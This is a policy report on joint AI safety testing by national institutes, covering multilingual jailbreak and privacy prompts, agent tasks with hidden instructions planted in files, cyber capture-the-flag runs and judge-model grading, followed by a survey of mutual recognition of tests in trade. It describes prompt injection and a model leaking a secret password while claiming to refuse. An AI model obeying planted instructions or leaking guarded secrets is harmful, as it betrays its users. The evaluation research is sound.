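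That borderline score probably understates the disagreement. The formula assumes that the two institutes' errors are independent, but they asked the same questions, and the model will often get the same ones wrong in both runs. The gap of 1.6 points is about 21 questions. Suppose the model got 31 questions right only in the American run and 10 right only in the British run. The score would then be (31 − 10) / √(31 + 10), or 3.3, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The institutes would have to exchange their results for each question, as well as their averages, to do this calculation.

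A low zeta score can mean that two results are too imprecise to reveal a difference. If one institute sees a model complete three of ten attacks on a simulated network and another sees it complete six, their results differ by 30 percentage points. With so few attempts, the combined uncertainty is about 21 points, so zeta is only 1.4, which counts as agreement. Two institutes can also get the same wrong result if they share a faulty test.

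### The same questions in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, though some languages had only part of it. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: privacy breaches, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaks.

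Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. The other participants, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea and the UK, helped translate prompts and grade answers. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, to see whether the computing environment changed the results. This was the exercise's most direct check on whether two institutes would get the same result, but the report's main findings do not compare the Japanese and Australian scores with Singapore's.

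Human graders judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not say which model got which score. Both generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but on privacy they did up to 14 points worse in English than in their best other language. They were weakest against jailbreaks and, in most languages, strongest on intellectual property.

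The translated versions of the test differed in more than language. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, but Eliot's copyright had expired there at the start of 2016, 50 years after the year he died, so the prompt no longer described anything illegal. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, and the poem is protected until the end of 2035. A model that reproduced it in full could therefore fail the British version of the test and pass the Canadian one.

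The models also didn't always answer in the language of the prompt. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and 62 per cent of answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. A score labelled "Japanese" may therefore partly measure how well the model's safeguards work when it writes in English.

### When a model does the grading

A third language model also graded every answer, so that the institutes could compare its grades with those of their human graders. Vij and colleagues found that the two sets of grades differed in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, the rate was 5 per cent or lower.

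The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also made plainer mistakes. In one French test, the model had instructions to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012", and the judge marked this as a successful defence. In another case, the judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger called Caleb who used illegal ammunition, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name.

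The 18.9 per cent figure matters because the two models' published average scores, 85.1 and 73.7 per cent, differ by only 11.4 points. If an institute used the judge alone, and the judge wrongly accepted far more of the weaker model's answers than the stronger one's, that difference could disappear. The published averages avoid this problem because they come from the human graders.

A judge that disagrees with people in 18.9 per cent of cases may shift the average score by less than 18.9 points, because wrongly accepted answers offset wrongly rejected ones. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of all answers and wrongly rejects 8.9 per cent, its average will be only 1.1 points too high. The average shifts by the full 18.9 points only if the mistakes are all wrong acceptances or all wrong rejections.

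The headline figure also seems to include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal, which do not affect whether it was acceptable. In French, the judge and the human graders disagreed in 8.3 per cent of cases overall, but they disagreed about acceptability in 3 per cent.

Japan's institute published enough detail to show the actual effect for one set of 400 prompts:

| Share of Japanese answers marked acceptable | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap |
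|---|---|---|---|
| By the judge model | 89.75% | 97.25% | 7.5 points |
| By human graders | 79.75% | 92.5% | 12.75 points |

In all 59 disagreements about acceptability, the judge was more lenient than the human graders. It was more lenient towards the weaker model than towards the stronger one, which shrank the gap between them by about 40 per cent but did not change their ranking. A country that wanted only to rank the models could have used the judge's marks, but one that required 85 per cent of answers to be acceptable would have wrongly passed Model 1 by using them.

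A partner could not correct for this by taking ten points off every score, because in Kiswahili the judge sometimes rejected answers that the Kenyan graders accepted. The human marks were also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The graders could also see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, so the exercise may have understated how often people and the judge disagree.

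### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a file system to carry out a task. Singapore's institute led the tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the tests for cyberattack.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the first part, in which two agents were given 156 tasks in each language. In some tasks, the user asked directly for something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, nobody intended harm, but carrying out the request could cause it, for example by posting a list of messages when one of them included a password.

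On average, one agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the other about 23 per cent. These figures are lower than those in the multilingual exercise, but the models and tasks were different. They are also hard to interpret, because refusing counted as a pass on harmful tasks but a failure on innocent ones. France's institute therefore recommended a separate pass rate for each type of task.

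An agent could also look safe because it was incompetent. One agent did better in Farsi than in English on tasks with hidden instructions. Canada's institute concluded that the agents were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi, not more cautious, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. A country that accepted the pass rate as evidence of good safeguards might find it badly out of date after the next model update.

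The institutes sometimes reported different figures for the same model. Canada's chapter gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, and France's gives it as 60 per cent. Neither chapter explains the difference. The institutes may have differed in how they counted tasks that nobody could classify, since leaving those tasks out of the total would raise the rate.

Two judge models graded the agents this time. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with the human graders in about 23 per cent of cases on average and the other in about 28 per cent. Across languages, the rates ranged from 15 to 41 per cent. The disagreement may be partly because an agent's work is harder to grade than a single answer. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders usually failed it because it had started, while some judge models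 passed it because it hadn't finished. Singapore's institute had also removed the judge models' marks from the main grading sheet, which probably made the human graders more independent than before.

For most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Their leniency also varied with the type of harm. In Farsi, one judge tended to be too lenient about fraud and too strict about leaks of sensitive information. An institute that checked this judge only on fraud would have learned little about how accurately it marked leaks.

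### Where the differences came from

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber part of the exercise. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the Office as one of only three members to do so. The three bodies gave two downloadable models, E and F, the same two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). Each model had ten attempts at every task. The bodies then changed one condition at a time.

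Across the three exercises, results varied for seven main reasons. The table gives an example of each from the second and third exercises.

| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Adding step-by-step instructions and an example lowered Model F's success on InterCode from 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Settings | Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average InterCode score by about 39% |
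| Elicitation | Doubling Model E's limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes |
| Software | One task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail |
| Translation | Some names changed in a task but not in the tool that the agent needed, so the tool could fail |
| Grader | An English and a French grader read similar answers about defeating copyright protection, and only the French one thought they gave usable instructions |
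| Random runs | Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others |

When the institutes analysed all the cyber runs together, they found no significant effect from changing the prompts or removing individual tools. Temperature clearly affected only one model, but the report is inconsistent about which. Its detailed analysis shows Model E getting worse at higher temperatures, while its list of lessons names Model F. The detailed data support Model E, so a foreign official who read only the lessons would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

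The token result may not apply to newer models either. Models E and F gained little after the first million tokens, but UK AISI has since found that stronger agents can solve harder tasks when given more tokens. Two institutes could therefore agree on a token limit that suits today's models but is too low for the next ones.

Random variation is the easiest source of disagreement to reduce. Model F passed some attempts and failed others on more than half of the InterCode tasks, so an institute that tried each task once would have recorded many passes and failures by luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so running ten reduced it little further.

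Software faults are harder to find. A search of the transcripts found signs of problems with the testing environment, such as missing files, in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. A more capable model might have found a way around these problems. But an evaluator could easily mistake such a failure for a lack of hacking skill, and a partner would not discover the error without the transcripts.

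The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any condition the institutes changed. Under the standard conditions, Model E succeeded in about 67 per cent of attempts on InterCode and about 10 per cent on Cybench, although both benchmarks are meant to measure cyber skill. Two institutes could therefore run their tests perfectly and still report very different results because they had picked different benchmarks.

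### Improving methods is not the same as relying on results

Of the three exercises, only the pilot compares different institutes' scores on the same test in its main findings. It shows that institutes can get nearly the same score when they share code and logs, at least on school maths. The later reports mostly give results by model, language or benchmark, so they show how much a method can affect a score but not how closely two institutes' scores match.

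The institutes designed the exercises to improve methods, so this is not a failure. UK AISI says the agent exercise was aimed at understanding problems of method "rather than examining test results and model capabilities". The institutes did not disclose in the two later reports which model got which score, and they did not set out to decide whether any of the models was safe to release.

The exercises involved some trust. For example, Kenya's graders worked on answers that Singapore's institute had generated. But the institutes had planned the tests together and could ask one another about anything odd. A country that receives a finished foreign report doesn't have that help. Testing whether it could still rely on the report would require one institute to evaluate a model alone and send its report to another. The second institute would write down what action it would recommend, then run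 its own test and see whether its recommendation changed. The Network has published no exercise of this kind.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement about good practice, in UK AISI's statement of areas of consensus:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before running it.
- Describe the methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- Suit the test conditions to the aim, which may be a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
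- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- Take steps to make results valid, including reporting their uncertainty.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these principles would have helped with the problems above. Reading transcripts would reveal a missing file, and a proper account of uncertainty would explain what "± 0.5" means. But they are only principles, and NIST called the consensus "preliminary". Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a model of how harm could occur, what to put first when money is short, how much to share, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model. The question about reports matters a good deal for recognition, because if one institute's report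 leaves out the temperature or the number of attempts, another can't tell whether a gap between their scores needs explaining.

The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES is more specific. It draws heavily on AI 800-2, NIST's January draft on benchmarks, and refers readers to that draft for much of the detail. The guidance separates how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

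This advice is sensible, but it would not have closed the gap in the pilot's reading test. Two institutes could both follow it, and one could report 82.7 for the model's best performance while the other reported 73.3 for its performance with basic instructions. A receiving country would have to know which of these each institute had measured.

On judge models, the guidance suggests using more than one, measuring how often they agree, and correcting their marks with a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge marks 4,000 answers and accepts 90 per cent. People then grade a random 400 of them and find that the judge was too lenient by ten points, as it was for Model 1 in Japanese. The corrected estimate is 80 per cent. If all the judge's errors run in that direction, the standard uncertainty is

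√(0.9 × 0.1 / 4000 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. With the 400 human marks alone, it would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2.0 points. The judge therefore makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but the human marks do most of the work, and each language and type of harm needs its own sample.

The guidance also warns that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests, so two institutes should not expect identical transcripts even if they copy every setting.

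The Network's guidance covers only automated tests that already exist, and mostly those that measure capability. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of human uplift, tests that need expert graders, and tests of a model's propensity to misbehave. This excludes many of the tests for the gravest harms, including attacks on simulated networks, jailbreaks, trials with novices in biology and simulations of loss of control. NAAIMES notes that many of the guidance's practices also apply to agents, and the Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance. For now, the detailed advice best fits the simplest tests, such as sets of questions about biology or chemistry.

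## How trade agreements recognise foreign tests and certificates

Governments routinely act on foreign test reports for physical goods. They have done so for several decades, with some expensive failures.

### From the laboratory to the foreign market

Suppose a German company wants to sell a wireless speaker in the United States. American rules limit how strongly the speaker may transmit, and a technical standard sets out how to measure this. A laboratory in Germany takes the measurements and writes a report. A certifier compares the report with the American limits and issues a certificate. The speaker can then go on sale without being tested in an American laboratory. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, can still have it tested later and act against the company if it fails.

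The regulator may never have seen the German laboratory, so it relies on accreditation. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent, its equipment is calibrated and its methods are valid. The laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty of its results and, where it can, compare its performance with other laboratories'. Accreditation covers only a stated list of tests. If the list includes radio signals but not batteries, the accreditation is not evidence that the laboratory can judge whether the speaker might catch fire.

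Certifiers have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which is largely about independence. A certifier may not help design a product it certifies, and whoever makes the final decision must not have carried out the evaluation.

A national accreditation body checks laboratories and certifiers against these standards, and its counterparts abroad check the accreditation body. According to *International recognition*, from the Inter American Accreditation Cooperation (IAAC), an accreditation body must usually pass an evaluation by a regional group before joining the worldwide arrangement, and is re-evaluated every four years. On 1 January 2026, a single organisation with a single recognition arrangement took over from two worldwide organisations, ILAC (mainly for laboratories) and IAF (mainly for certifiers) (Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, 2026). It also covers the organisers of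 proficiency tests, in which laboratories measure the same sample and compare results, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from the international measurement bureau BIPM.

*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) points out that arrangements between accreditation bodies place no obligations on governments. A regulator can treat accreditation as good evidence of competence and still insist on its own checks. The British accreditation body, UKAS, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", which is too strong where the law requires a test.

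### What the WTO asks of governments

Article 6 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) requires members to accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own. The obligation applies only if members are satisfied that those procedures give an equivalent assurance that the product meets the rules, so governments have a good deal of room for judgement.

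The importing government decides whether it is satisfied with foreign tests and certificates. It can ask for talks about the foreign laboratories' competence, and it can limit acceptance to laboratories that the exporting government has designated. It must take accreditation into account but doesn't have to treat it as sufficient. The duty to accept another country's rules as equivalent is weaker still, since a government only has to give this "positive consideration". In practice, a government that distrusts a foreign laboratory can usually justify testing again, although *Facilitating Trade through Regulatory Cooperation*, from the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), suggests that these provisions help traders avoid duplicate procedures.

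The TBT Agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, and members had notified the WTO of about 139 by 2016. Governments also have simpler options. Japan has designated foreign testers itself for a few types of product, to avoid the cost of maintaining agreements. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted only seven such testers, however. Hong Kong accepts telecoms testers accredited under an Asia-Pacific arrangement without asking for anything in return. For low-risk goods, a government can let manufacturers declare that their own products meet the rules, so there is no foreign certificate to recognise.

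### Goods, services and AI models

The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it applies to an AI model only if the model counts as a good. A model inside a toy or a car is part of a good. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers abroad looks much more like a service. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated gambling websites run from Antigua as a cross-border supply of services to Americans, and a chatbot reaches its users in much the same way. Models that people download and run themselves are harder to classify. WTO members began discussing in 1998 how to treat software delivered online but have not reached general agreement.

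Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services allows, but does not require, a government to recognise a service supplier's education, experience, licences or certificates. It was written with people such as architects and accountants in mind, and it concerns the supplier more than any particular product. A licence for an AI company would fit the article better than a cyberattack score for one version of its model.

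Article VII restricts favouritism. If Britain recognised Japanese certificates for AI companies under an agreement, it would have to give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable one. Kenya could then ask for the same treatment, though Britain could refuse if Kenya's certificates were less reliable.

Recital 127 of the EU's AI Act links the recognition of foreign assessors to the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers goods. This suggests that the EU leans towards treating AI systems as products. Whether a model is a good or a service affects governments' obligations more than what they are allowed to do. Two countries could agree to accept each other's AI tests in either case.

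### The importer's rules or the exporter's

Most recognition agreements are the narrow kind in the kettle example, where both countries keep their own rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues call these "traditional" agreements.

Two countries can make such an agreement even if their values differ. A laboratory in Singapore could run China's content test for a company that wanted to offer a chatbot in China, and Singapore would not have to endorse the political views behind the test. But the company would still need a separate test for each country with different rules, so it would save less than one might expect from the term "mutual recognition".

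Countries sign an "enhanced" agreement after they have aligned their rules. The EU and the United States signed one for marine equipment in 2004. Both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, so each could accept the other's certificates for 49 types of equipment without further testing.

The most ambitious arrangements accept the exporter's rules even where they differ from the importer's. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two such arrangements for goods, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Under the second, a product that is legal to sell in Australia is generally legal to sell in New Zealand, and vice versa. The two governments assume that their rules have equivalent aims unless they have listed an exception. The exceptions include gaming machines, risky foods and road vehicles. The governments could assume this because their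 countries had similar incomes, institutions and legal traditions. Australia's Productivity Commission warned that regulators did not always apply the arrangement and that the growing list of exceptions could make it less useful.

Governments still make agreements on conformity assessment. Britain and Switzerland signed one in December 2025, and it reached the British Parliament in September 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Work package for Agreement, done at Bern on 11 December 2025*. Separate, specialised arrangements cover chemicals, secure computing products and aircraft.

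### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The best-documented attempt at traditional recognition, and a cautionary one, is the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the EU and the United States. They signed it in 1998 after four years of negotiation and heavy lobbying by business leaders. It had six annexes, each covering a different sector. Its preamble set the demanding requirement that recognition give each side assurance equivalent to that of its own procedures.

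| Annex | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Worked from December 2000 | Much of the industry already used international standards |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) | Worked from December 2000 | Both sides designated dozens of testers |
| Recreational boats | Worked from June 2000 until 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the annex did not cover |
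| Electrical safety | Never operated | The American workplace safety regulator rejected European testers |
| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | The two sides regulated risk differently and did not finish building confidence |
| Drug-factory inspections | Never fully implemented | The American drug regulator would not treat the EU as one system |

Pelkmans and de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, concluded that the agreement had worked for only about a fifth of the export flows involved.

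The electrical safety annex failed because the two sides disagreed over who could inspect the testing laboratories. Under its text, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was to rely on European authorities to inspect European laboratories. OSHA insisted on visiting the laboratories itself and began charging for this in 2000. It also rejected some applications because they were incomplete or not in English. The European Commission thought this broke the agreement. OSHA complained that the Commission had passed on applications from 15 countries without much review.

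Incentives made this worse, because the annex offered European exporters much more than American ones and left OSHA with most of the extra work. American manufacturers could already declare that their electrical goods met European rules, while European manufacturers needed approval from an OSHA-recognised laboratory.

Under the drug annex, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to examine every EU country's laws and inspectors. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance, and complained that it had too little money for the work. Examining each country was reasonable, because inspectors' practices did differ between them. It was also feasible, since Canada evaluated the same 15 national systems in less time than the Americans had allowed themselves.

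Even the successful annexes mattered less than their designers had hoped. American boat makers mostly kept paying European certifiers they already knew, and in 2012 the Commission still listed no American certifiers for boats. In telecoms, the EU soon began accepting manufacturers' own declarations, which made recognition less important for exports to Europe. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that traditional agreements are easiest to reach for lightly regulated products, where companies need them least.

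In 2004 the Commission changed its policy, deciding that further traditional agreements were not worth pursuing where the two sides' rules differed, and that a political agreement could not guarantee that an independent regulator would carry it out. An agreement to accept AI tests could face the same problem. Trade ministers could sign it, but whether it worked would depend on the evaluators and regulators who had to use those tests.

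### How recognition of drug inspections was rebuilt

The second attempt at the drug annex started with the inspectors. A 2012 law allowed the FDA to recognise foreign inspections if it found the foreign authority capable of meeting American requirements. It also let the agency share certain trade secrets with foreign governments without the company's written consent, so it could exchange full inspection reports with them.

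In 2014 the FDA began observing the EU's audits of drug regulators, in which inspectors from two countries assess the regulator of a third. It first observed British and Norwegian inspectors auditing Sweden's regulator, and had observed 13 more audits by March 2017, according to the FDA's *Mutual Recognition promises new framework for pharmaceutical inspections*. The auditors used 78 indicators and watched the regulator's inspectors at work in factories.

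The FDA then made its own assessment of each country. The new annex, published as *Decision No 1/2017* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), lists what a national authority had to send:

- an audit report and the documents behind it
- a questionnaire about conflicts of interest
- four inspection reports
- the training records of the inspectors who wrote them
- its procedures for training inspectors and completing reports
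- a list of the factories it oversees

The FDA judged these authorities against seven criteria, including legal powers, resources, skilled inspectors and the ability to act against unsafe medicines. An authority could count as "capable" even if its procedures differed from the FDA's. The EU also assessed the FDA, through an audit and a comparison of the two sides' legal requirements.

The annex also set deadlines for the FDA, which had to assess eight authorities before recognition could begin in November 2017, and all 28 by 15 July 2019. If it missed the second deadline after receiving complete applications on time, the annex would end. It recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July 2019. According to *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), recognition expanded to veterinary medicines in 2023, the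 FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities in May 2026, and human vaccines are still outside the working scope.

Under the US-EU mutual recognition agreement, accepting an inspection document means "to rely on the factual findings" in it, which is less than the word "recognition" implies. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) confirms that neither side has to copy the other's enforcement decision. For example, if French inspectors find contaminated equipment in a factory near Lyon, France can declare that the factory does not comply, which stops sales of its products in the EU. The FDA can use the same findings and instead send a warning letter, which is only a notice to the company.

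Either side can also refuse a document if, for example, the report is inconsistent or a product later proves defective. They can suspend an authority, and they can still inspect a factory themselves, although this should be exceptional. Recognised EU authorities are audited again every five or six years, and the FDA may observe. These safeguards probably made the agreement easier to sign, because no regulator had to depend entirely on another's work.

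Recognising each other's inspections saves work, though how much is hard to measure. EU inspectors carried out 129 inspections in the United States in 2016, according to FDAnews' *FDA to Recognize GMP Inspections From Eight EU Countries*. Each side can now send inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere. Since October 2025, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, case by case.

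The FDA needed about five years to assess 28 authorities that already worked under common EU law and audited one another. AI institutes have much less to build on, and would have to agree on what makes an evaluator competent before they could begin assessing each other. But they could adopt the same basic arrangement, in which each side trusts the other's factual findings and makes its own decisions.

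### Switzerland and the EU's new device rules

Recognition can also end after working well for years. Under a 1999 agreement, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices because their rules were equivalent. When a stricter EU regulation took effect on 26 May 2021, the two sides had not updated the agreement, so recognition stopped that day. The European Commission informed manufacturers of this in its *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021).

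Switzerland had revised its medical device law to match the EU's, and the revision took effect on the same date as the EU's, 26 May 2021, according to Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021). The obstacle was political, because the EU wanted a wider agreement on how Switzerland would keep up with EU law. The Swiss government decided that day not to sign it. The law firm Streichenberg reports that the Commission then declined to update the recognition agreement.

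In March the European Commission (2021) had proposed a smaller change that would keep existing Swiss certificates valid for as long as comparable EU ones. The two sides did not agree on it, so Swiss manufacturers had to meet the same requirements as those in any other non-EU country. When Swiss makers of diagnostic tests came under the same requirements in May 2022, Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission* told them that they would need a representative in the EU and new labels.

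Losing recognition hurt Switzerland, the smaller partner, more than the EU. The trade article *EU-Switzerland* reports that Switzerland sent 46 per cent of its device exports to the EU, while the EU got only 10 per cent of its device imports from Switzerland. Because of this imbalance, the EU could use recognition as leverage in a dispute about something else.

Swiss manufacturers may regain recognition under a new package of agreements between the EU and Switzerland. The European Parliament approved the package in November 2026, with 584 votes in favour, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). By then the manufacturers had been without recognition for more than five years.

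AI evaluators revise their tests far more often than the EU revises its device law. An agreement that names a particular benchmark or threshold could be out of date within months, and a government unhappy about chips or tariffs could refuse to renew it. A rule for updating the tests and a period in which old results stay valid would reduce both risks.

### What recognition does for trade

Most research on these agreements is about whether they increase trade. Correia de Brito and colleagues summarise a survey of the literature up to mid-2009. Nine of the surveyed studies used interviews, questionnaires or case studies to examine recognition agreements. Six found a clear increase in trade, and three found little or no effect. Three other studies analysed trade statistics, and two of them found an increase. The third covered the agreement between the EU and Australia in four sectors, only two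 or three years after it took effect, which may have been too soon to detect a change.

In a later statistical study, Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012) found that trade between partners was about 7 per cent higher when their regional trade agreement included commitments on technical barriers. These commitments include more than recognition, so the 7 per cent is not the effect of accepting foreign tests alone. Adopting the same rules raised trade more than mutual recognition did, but for conformity assessment, recognition raised trade more than adopting the same procedures, perhaps because two countries with identical procedures can still each test the same product.

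The possible savings from recognising foreign tests and certificates are fairly small. A 2013 estimate put the cost of regulatory barriers at 25.4 per cent of the value of EU goods sold to the United States, and 21.5 per cent in the other direction. Correia de Brito and colleagues think repeat testing and certification account for only a few percentage points of this. Telecoms equipment supports their view, because barriers still cost roughly 19 to 23 per cent there even though the telecoms annex worked. Most of the expense comes from making products to different rules. However, these estimates leave out delays, and a few months' wait could matter more to an AI company than the price of a test.

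Countries outside an agreement can lose trade. Chen and Mattoo (2008) found that exports from excluded countries, mainly poorer ones, tended to fall when an agreement covered only goods made by its members. Few agreements have this condition.

Some of the growth in trade might have happened without the agreements, because governments tend to sign them with countries they already trust and trade with. The trade figures also do not show whether products tested abroad were as safe as those tested at home, which an authority would most want to know before relying on a foreign AI evaluation. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that governments rarely even report how often they use their recognition agreements.

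## Recognition of tests for chemicals, secure computing products and aircraft

Governments have separate recognition schemes for chemicals, secure computing products, aircraft and smart home devices. These schemes are better guides to AI than those for products such as kettles, because they deal with slow or hidden harms, deliberate attackers, or designs too complicated for any authority to check every part.

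### Chemicals

Before a company sells a new pesticide, governments want to know whether it causes cancer, kills fish or stays in the soil. Testing one active ingredient costs about €21.5 million, and a government needs almost two person-years to review the results, according to *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 1981 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a binding decision so that companies would not have to repeat these tests in every country.

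The resulting system is called Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). Under its rules, as the OECD sets them out, every member must accept a foreign safety study that meets three conditions:

1. The laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP).
2. A national monitoring programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. That programme has passed an evaluation by the OECD.

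The Test Guidelines explain how to do particular tests. *Experiences from the OECD with Hazard Assessment and Its Tools* (Carregal Romero, 2025) counts about 160 of them, on topics such as physical properties, health effects and what happens to a chemical in the environment. GLP covers how a laboratory runs and records any study, including its staff, equipment, written procedures, quality checks and stored samples. The system needs the Test Guidelines as well as GLP because a laboratory could follow GLP perfectly while using a test that measures the wrong thing.

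Suppose a laboratory in India feeds a new pesticide to rats for two years and meets all three conditions. Canada must accept the study and cannot ask for a new one just because the work took place in India. But Canada still decides whether the number of tumours is worrying, how much of the pesticide may remain on food, and whether farmers may use it at all. MAD doesn't cover these assessments, Carregal Romero explains, because they have to fit each country's own laws, although a country may choose to accept another's assessment. Countries often reach different decisions. In 2018 the EU banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees, while the United States still allowed many of the same uses.

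Members check one another's monitoring programmes. National inspectors visit laboratories and audit individual studies, and every ten years a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates the national programme. If a member has good reason to doubt a laboratory in another country, it can ask that country's authority about the laboratory's record. Companies can also tell the OECD when a government rejects a study that it should have accepted. This chain of checks resembles the one for accreditation, except that it places a duty on governments.

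Seven countries outside the OECD are also full members of the system: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. According to the OECD, a new country starts as a provisional member and must accept other members' data, but those members do not have to accept its data until three foreign experts have visited and the OECD has approved its monitoring programme. Membership can also be limited to certain types of product. The OECD noted that, as of 2021, Argentina's covered industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants), but not medicines.

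In OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, published in 2019, the organisation estimated that its whole chemicals programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year after costs. Roughly two thirds of the savings come from pesticides. The OECD assumed that companies develop 11 new pesticides a year and sell each one in 3.5 regions of the world on average. Testing all 11 once costs

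11 × €21.5 million = €236.5 million.

Without MAD, it assumed, authorities in the other 2.5 regions would refuse 35 per cent of the data, and companies would have to repeat that share of the tests. The saving is therefore

2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million = €207 million.

The 35 per cent is the weakest part of this calculation, because it comes from a survey of the companies that benefit. If authorities would refuse only 20 per cent, the saving on pesticides would fall to €118 million, still many times the programme's annual cost of about €8 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative, since countries might well refuse more data if they all used different methods. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delays, which companies think could be as large as the savings on tests. MAD also spares about 22,800 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

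The system's rules on laboratory practice were largely a response to fraud. In the 1970s American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories, had invented results for products already on the market. The FDA then wrote GLP rules, and the OECD developed an international version soon afterwards. Inspections and stored records make fraud harder but cannot rule it out, and one dishonest laboratory can now mislead dozens of governments because they accept the same results.

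The OECD lists several challenges. The programme depends on voluntary contributions of money and experts, and agreement on new methods may slow as the science gets harder and more countries take part. Chemical production is also moving to countries outside the OECD. China, the world's largest producer of chemicals, does not belong to the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, so members have no duty under it to accept Chinese data.

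The most useful part of MAD for AI is that it separates data from decisions, so governments with different thresholds could use the same test record. The GLP rules could also be adapted for AI, because good records matter for any kind of test.

The Test Guidelines are a poorer model for AI testing. A laboratory can use the same published method for decades, because publishing it does not change how a chemical behaves in the test. Once an AI benchmark is public, later models may be trained on it and learn the answers, as may have happened with ExploitBench. OECD members can take years to agree on a method, but an AI test that took that long might be too easy by the time anyone used it.

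### Secure computing products

A bank that buys a firewall cannot easily tell whether the developer's security claims are true. Common Criteria is an international standard for checking such claims. A laboratory examines the product and its documents, then a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), other governments accept that certificate as evidence that a competent laboratory did the evaluation properly.

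The certificate gives an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which describes how closely the evaluator looked:

| Level | What the evaluator examines, in simplified form |
|---|---|
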